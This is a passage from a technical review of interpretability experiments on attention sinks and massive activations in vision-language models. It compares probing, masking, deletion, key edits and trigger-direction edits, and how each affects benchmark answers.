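Luo and colleagues probed only encoder tokens. Choi and colleagues extended the method to sinks that form in the language model by training probes at each language-model layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. The probes predicted the number of objects, the size of the largest one, and which colours and shapes were present. They again compared the sinks with five random tokens per image, but this time excluded any token that became a sink in any layer.

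Accuracy was higher for both kinds of sink token than for ordinary tokens on all four tasks, especially in the early and middle layers. The gap was largest for counting, which depends on the whole scene. For colour and shape, the gap gradually closed in later layers. Accuracy for the sinks stayed stable or rose with depth, so the massive activation does not erase the information in the token.

This result is surprising for sinks that look ordinary when they leave the encoder. One possible explanation is that CLIP stores some global information in patches without a high norm. Probing the same patches at the encoder's output would show whether the information is already there or the language model adds it.

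However, Zhang and colleagues found that sinks pass on little of what they contain. In the four sink-bearing models without a sliding window, the sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with the text sink's value vector, compared with about −0.1 for the median image token. An image sink therefore mostly adds a small amount of what the text sink already supplies. Removing the sinks' contribution hardly changes the direction of a head's output, since the outputs before and after have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

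A sink's contribution is small compared with the whole output, but not necessarily compared with that of a single ordinary patch. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four sinks share 66% of the attention on roughly 3,300 image tokens, so each gets more than 500 times an even share. Even with a value vector a tenth of the usual length, such a sink would add more than 50 times as much as an ordinary token with an even share. The sink's value vector also has a cosine of only 0.7 to 0.8 with the text sink's, so it has a perpendicular part, 60% to 71% of its full length, which could vary with the image. Replacing each sink's value vector with its average over many images would test whether this part matters.

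The results from the probes and the value vectors are compatible, because a probe reads the hidden state before RMSNorm and an attention head reads it afterwards. When one massive activation dominates a hidden state of $D$ dimensions, RMSNorm scales an entry of the layer's median size to about

$$\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\Psi}$$

before the learned factors. In Qwen3-VL-8B, where Ψ can exceed 20,000, this is about 0.003. A probe can give such small entries large weights, but the matrix $W_V$ has to serve all the other tokens as well.

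In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest sink in an image typically has a Ψ between 500 and 1,000, so the same entry would be about 0.06 to 0.13. LLaVA's sinks may therefore pass on more image-specific information than those in Qwen3-VL-8B. Choi and colleagues probed only LLaVA, and Zhang and colleagues measured value vectors only in other models, so their results can't be combined into an account of any one model.

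Some evidence also suggests that sinks in the newer models contain less information about the image to begin with. In Ngnawé and colleagues' photograph with two patches of sky, the ordinary patch decodes to the word "sky", while the one that becomes a sink decodes to a repetitive pattern, though this is only one example. They also find that tokens that later become sinks share the least with the other image tokens, but this is only weak evidence because a summary of an image need not resemble its individual patches.

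Gemma-4's sinks are the exception, because their value vectors have ordinary length. Removing their contribution leaves a head's output with a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to 0.67 to the original. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reads these tokens. But these vectors could still be the same for every image. Probing them would show whether they carry information about the image or only a constant bias.

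## What removing sink tokens does to answers

In text-only models, the effect of removing a massive activation depends on what replaces it. Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. Setting these few values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on a group of question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Replacing the values with their averages over many texts left accuracy at 68.94% and perplexity at 5.47.

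LLaMA-2-7B therefore needs these values to be large, but they don't have to vary with the text. Experiments on sink image tokens are less drastic, because the text sink stays in place and can absorb the attention that the image tokens lose. Some of these experiments delete the sink image tokens or stop text tokens from attending to them. Others change only the sink tokens' keys or prevent their massive activations.

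### Blocking the text from the sink tokens

Kang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. In every layer, they masked the image tokens with φ ≥ 20 by setting the attention scores from all text tokens to these image tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. The model's performance hardly changed. When they instead masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens, performance fell by an amount they call significant.

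To explain the result, they measured how much each image token adds to a text token:

$$c_{i,j} = \|\alpha_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}\|$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines a head's value matrix with the matrix that writes the head's output back to the hidden state. So $c_{i,j}$ is the length of the vector that token $j$ adds to token $i$ through that head. On average, this length was much smaller for sink tokens than for image tokens as a whole, even though sink tokens have far larger attention weights.

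Kang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the masking experiment. Setting attention scores to minus infinity puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so its reaction may not reflect the tokens' normal role. The control also draws new tokens in every layer, whereas the sink tokens stay mostly the same. At eight tokens per layer over 32 layers, the control hides about 208 different patches, more than a third of the image, but typically each in only one or two layers.

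The drop in the control is surprising, because each hidden patch stays visible in some 30 other layers and LLaVA-1.5-7B tolerates much larger losses. *CAPA* (Jha and Kim, 2026), a study of ways to discard image tokens, kept only every fourth one from layer 5 on. The model's accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs, fell only from 76.6% to 72.8%. The drop in the control may come more from changing the mask between layers than from lost information. Hiding one fixed set of ordinary patches in all layers would be a fairer comparison.

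Masking stops text tokens from attending to the sink tokens, but later image tokens still can, and the text tokens can attend to those. A sink near the top of the picture has hundreds of image tokens after it, so if its content matters, some of it could still reach the answer through them.

### Deleting the tokens

Fan and colleagues closed this detour by deleting tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input, so that nothing in the language model could read them. They found the tokens through the word fragments closest to each group and tested the model on four groups of benchmarks:

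| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text in images | Vision-centric tasks | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Language-model-born sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| High-norm encoder tokens | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| Both | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |

The overall average was 52.7 before removal and 52.7 or 52.8 after, and no group of benchmarks moved by more than 0.4 points. This is better evidence than the masking result because it doesn't rely on infinite scores, covers more kinds of question, and includes the high-norm encoder tokens that the rule φ ≥ 20 can miss. Fan and colleagues also found that attention shifted from the sinks that form in the language model to text sinks in the system prompt.

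The average was also 52.8 when the sinks that form in the language model stayed in the input but skipped the feed-forward network of layer 2, which helps make them sinks. When they also skipped the feed-forward network of layer 1 and the attention step of layer 2, the average was 52.9. So LLaVA's scores on these benchmarks don't depend on these tokens being sinks, either.

Fan and colleagues report that removing the sink and dead tokens together, about 40% of the image tokens, did not lower performance. If LLaVA can lose some 230 tokens without harm, its stable scores after losing about ten sink tokens don't show that those ten are less useful than ordinary tokens.

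The same problem affects a deletion test by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked the image tokens by attention at layer 20 and kept only the top half or the top quarter for the remaining layers. The sinks ranked high on the ordinary attention map, so they were kept. When the researchers first removed the sinks' extra attention from the map, keeping the top quarter discarded them. Every answer on V\*, the benchmark of questions about small objects, was the same in all settings, with accuracy at 73%. But discarding most of the ordinary tokens made no difference either, possibly because the information needed from the image had already reached the text tokens by layer 20 of 36.

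In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B with an average image token. Replacing the patches that showed an object cut the model's accuracy at identifying it by more than 70%. Replacing high-norm encoder tokens had far less effect. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the high-norm tokens to recognise an object, but little evidence about whether it needs them for questions about the whole scene.

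### Changing only the keys

Zhang and colleagues' key edit leaves hidden states and value vectors alone. They compared the models' multiple-choice answers on V\* before and after applying it in every layer:

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer as before | Largest share of image attention on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% → 73% | 99% | 25% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% → 73% | 98% | 24% → 5% |
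| InternVL3.5-8B | 71% → 68% | 94% | 34% → 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 50% → 50% | 97% | 57% → 2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68% → 65% | 85% | 15% → 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 44% → 44% | 96% | 32% → 30% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 39% → 36% | 78% | 41% → 39% |

In the first four models, the edit largely removes the sinks' attention, and accuracy shifts by at most three points. That is a small change, since two unedited runs of the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B differed by two points. It fits the sinks' short value vectors. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

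Small differences could build up in answers longer than a single letter, so Zhang and colleagues had InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B reason step by step on 60 questions, for up to 192 tokens, with the edit active throughout. At each position, they compared the edited model's probabilities for the next token with the original model's. The divergence was about ten times the divergence caused by changing only the attention software, but it stayed at a few thousandths of a nat and did not grow as the text got longer.

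Gemma-4's answers change more often than the other models' answers, and its first-token probabilities diverge by up to 0.53 nats, compared with at most 0.004 in the first four models. We can't infer the effect of removing Gemma-4's sinks from these changes, because the edit barely weakens the sinks. Their large share of the attention output is better evidence that the model uses them. A proper removal test would mask the sinks in the sliding-window layers.

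The edit can also reduce accuracy by creating a sink. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, lost seven points on V\* and 13 to 14 on HR-Bench, a benchmark of questions about very large images. Zhang and colleagues traced the loss to layer 2, where the edit had given some ordinary tokens nearly 1,000 times the attention they would have received if it were spread evenly. When they left the first quarter of the network unedited, accuracy on V\* was 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the original model.

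In all these experiments, the softmax redistributes the freed attention. Kang and colleagues instead move 60% of the sinks' attention to other image tokens, which raises benchmark scores slightly when limited to heads that focus on the image. When they did this in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer respond, and its scores on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

That method removes attention from text sinks as well as image sinks. Zhang and colleagues removed it only from image sinks, in every head of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The relevant object then received two to three times as much attention, but accuracy stayed about the same. The two experiments used different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the text sink is the one these models need.

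### Preventing the massive activation

The trigger edit, with which Ngnawé and colleagues remove the trigger direction $t$ from the input to the switch block's feed-forward network, acts one step earlier. In place of an image token's state $\bar{x}_i$ after the block's attention step, the network receives

$$\bar{x}_i' = \bar{x}_i - (t \cdot \bar{x}_i)\,t$$

The intervention applies to every image token. It changes only the feed-forward network's input, so the hidden state keeps its component along $t$. For ordinary tokens that component is close to zero, so the network's output barely changes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.999 between the outputs before and after the intervention.

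For each model, the table shows the share of 200 yes-or-no questions on which a massive activation formed. It also shows the change in VQAv2 accuracy and in CIDEr, which scores captions by comparing them with human-written ones.

| Model | Massive activation, before → after | VQAv2, change in points | CIDEr, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49% → 0% | 0.0 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71% → 0% | −0.6 | +0.003 |
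| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9% → 0% | +0.1 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% → 0% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 4.5% → 0% | 0.0 | −0.005 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 16% → 3% | −0.4 | +0.010 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.5% → 32.5% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 61% → 16.5% | +0.2 | −0.001 |
| Molmo2-8B | 100% → 45.5% | −0.3 | +0.008 |
| Pixtral-12B | 100% → 0% | +2.6 | +0.158 |

After the edit, massive activations disappear completely in six of the ten models. In the first eight rows of the table, 1,599 of the 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Based on the percentages there, only about 610 of those 1,600 runs had a massive activation before the edit, and about 104 had one after it. The edit therefore removed it in at least 500 runs, and at most one of those answers changed, which is still a strong result for yes-or-no questions.

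Removing the trigger direction changes the wording of the other two models, Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B. Molmo2-8B wrote exactly the same caption for 53% of the images, and Pixtral-12B for only 13%. Removing a random direction instead left 88% and 63% of the captions the same, so the trigger direction has a specific effect. But the captions didn't get worse. Molmo2-8B's scores barely changed, and Pixtral-12B's went up.

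These are the only two models with a massive activation on every question, so the edit always has something to remove. This can't fully explain the changed outputs, because Qwen3-VL-4B has one on 71% of questions and its outputs barely change. In Pixtral-12B, the edit also comes in the third of 40 layers, so the remaining layers can amplify any difference. Its image token remains an attention sink after the edit, so losing the sink can't explain the new captions. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open what massive activations are for, and note that stable answers don't rule out a role in other conditions, such as questions about several images or about video.

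### Changing the image instead of the model

The image corruptions that can move a massive activation to another patch can also create or remove one. Ngnawé and colleagues tested six of them on 200 questions in each of the ten spiking models. In these 12,000 runs, the corruption created a massive activation 3,152 times and removed one 476 times. The overall rate can change little even when many questions gain or lose a massive activation. Brightening the images for Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the share with one only from 41% to 39%, but 39 questions gained one and 43 lost one.

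The yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 73.5% to 96.5% of the corrupted runs. This result is weak evidence about massive activations, because blur and noise can also change an answer by making an object harder to see.

Much smaller, deliberate changes to the image are more informative. Ngnawé and colleagues changed each colour value by at most one step on the 0–255 scale. In the eight models where some images lacked a massive activation, this created one in 53% to 100% of those images. Changes of the same size removed an existing massive activation in 95% to 100% of cases in those eight models and in Pixtral-12B. Molmo2-8B needed somewhat larger changes. The yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of all attempts. In one example, InternVL3.5-14B's largest Ψ rose from 204 to 19,628, and its answer was "cheese" both times.

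Open-ended answers changed more, with accuracy on VQAv2 moving by 0.6 to 4.9 points and CIDEr by up to 0.11. In most models, these changes were larger than those caused by the trigger edit, though the altered pixels may have caused some of the difference directly. Ngnawé and colleagues also applied the trigger edit to the altered images in the eight models where the image changes had created massive activations. The edit removed the new massive activations in five models and reduced them in the other three. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions did not change, so massive activations seem to make no difference, at least for those questions.

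### Evidence that some sink tokens matter

Luo and colleagues ran two complementary tests on LLaVA. In one, the model's only visual input was the high-norm encoder tokens. In the other, it received everything except those tokens. They used 600 pairs of images and questions from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how far each question concerned the image as a whole. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

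- global tasks, with simple images
- local tasks, with complex images and questions about details
- mixed tasks, which include everything else

LLaVA did well on global tasks when given only the high-norm tokens, but it did better on local tasks without them. Luo and colleagues conclude that these tokens hold a useful summary of the image, which can make answers worse when a question depends on details.

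The result for global tasks shows that a few tokens can be enough, but not that the model needs them. The result may also partly reflect the questions, since several of the benchmarks include science or mathematics problems that a language model can sometimes answer from the text alone. A run with no image would show how much the few tokens add. The sample is also small. If the three groups are about equal in size, a difference of three points amounts to six questions.

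Luo and colleagues also tried giving the high-norm tokens more influence by moving them to the front of the image sequence, where all other image tokens can attend to them. This improved scores in four models, though mostly by tiny amounts. Scores on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the average over four general benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points.

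Jha and Kim object to treating all sinks as useless for a different reason. They measured how much each image token adds to the hidden state of the latest token in the answer:

$$C_j = \Big\|\sum_{h} \alpha_{j,h}\,(x_j W_{V,h})\,W_{O,h}\Big\|$$

Kang and colleagues measured the length of each head's contribution separately, whereas this formula sums the contributions of all heads $h$ before measuring the length. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the tokens with φ above 20 fell into two clusters. Jha and Kim call the low-contribution tokens "probability dumps" and consider them safe to remove. They call the high-contribution tokens "structural anchors" and write that removing them leads to "immediate representational collapse".

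The main text of *CAPA* offers only indirect evidence, as it has no experiment that removes the anchors alone. Jha and Kim kept a quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens from layer 5 on. The model scored 74.8% on VQAv2 when they chose the tokens by contribution and 72.1% when they chose them by attention. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the scores were 46.7% and 42.6%. Choosing by contribution evidently works better, but the two rules also keep different ordinary patches, so the gap can't be attributed to the anchors.

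In Qwen2.5-VL, where φ ≥ 20 selects nearly every image token, the anchors may be informative patches rather than sinks. The distinction is more interesting in LLaVA-1.5, where the same cut-off selects only seven or eight tokens. Kang and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little on average, but one or two could still contribute a lot. Deleting only those would test the claim.

### Whether the benchmarks would reveal a loss

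Yes-or-no answers are an insensitive measure of how an edit affects a model. Two models that guess at random agree half the time, and an edit that makes the correct answer less likely has no visible effect until the other answer becomes the more likely one. Even when Ngnawé and colleagues set the switch block's feed-forward input to zero for all image tokens, which removes everything the feed-forward network would have written to them, 99% of the yes-or-no answers stayed the same in the median model and 94% in the worst case. Removing only the massive activation changes much less, so a modest loss from it would hardly show up in answers to the same questions.

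POPE asks whether a particular object is present, and V\* asks about small details. Under Luo and colleagues' account, a summary of the whole image helps least with such questions, so Kang and colleagues' masking and Zhang and colleagues' key edit would probably give much the same results whether or not some sinks hold a useful summary.

Fan and colleagues' deletion test is harder to dismiss, because scores on some of its benchmarks can fall sharply when image tokens are removed. When Jha and Kim kept only every fourth image token, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost less than four points on VQAv2 but nearly 16 on TextVQA. But in Fan and colleagues' test, deleting the sinks did not lower scores for reading text in images. That rules out a substantial role for sinks in reading, but reading also depends on details. The average scores could still hide a loss on questions about the whole scene, particularly if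 deleting the tokens improves answers to other questions.

### Whether the studies removed the same tokens

The experiments don't all affect the same tokens:

| Study | Models | Tokens affected in each image | What remains after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Seven or eight with φ ≥ 20 | Other image tokens can still read them |
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Both groups of sinks, found by word fragment | Nothing |
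| Luo and colleagues | LLaVA | Three to five with a high encoder norm | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten newer models | Those with aligned keys, about seven in Qwen3-VL-8B | The hidden state and the value vector |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | Ten spiking models | Those aligned with the trigger, often just one | The token, and sometimes its attention |

The two most similar experiments are by Fan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, who remove nearly the same high-norm encoder tokens from the same kind of model. Fan and colleagues find no change, but Luo and colleagues find an effect that depends on the question. The results are compatible if gains on local questions offset losses on global ones in Fan and colleagues' benchmarks. Sorting those benchmarks' questions by Luo and colleagues' criteria would test this.

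Results for both the key edit and the trigger edit are available for four models: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. In the first three, both edits leave the answers nearly unchanged. In Pixtral-12B, the key edit removes the sink's attention and leaves 97% of single-letter answers the same. The trigger edit removes the massive activation but leaves the attention sink, and it changes 87% of captions. Pixtral-12B may therefore rely on the massive activation for something other than attracting attention. The gap could also arise because a caption counts as changed if a single word differs. Comparing captions of the same images under both edits would show which explanation is right.
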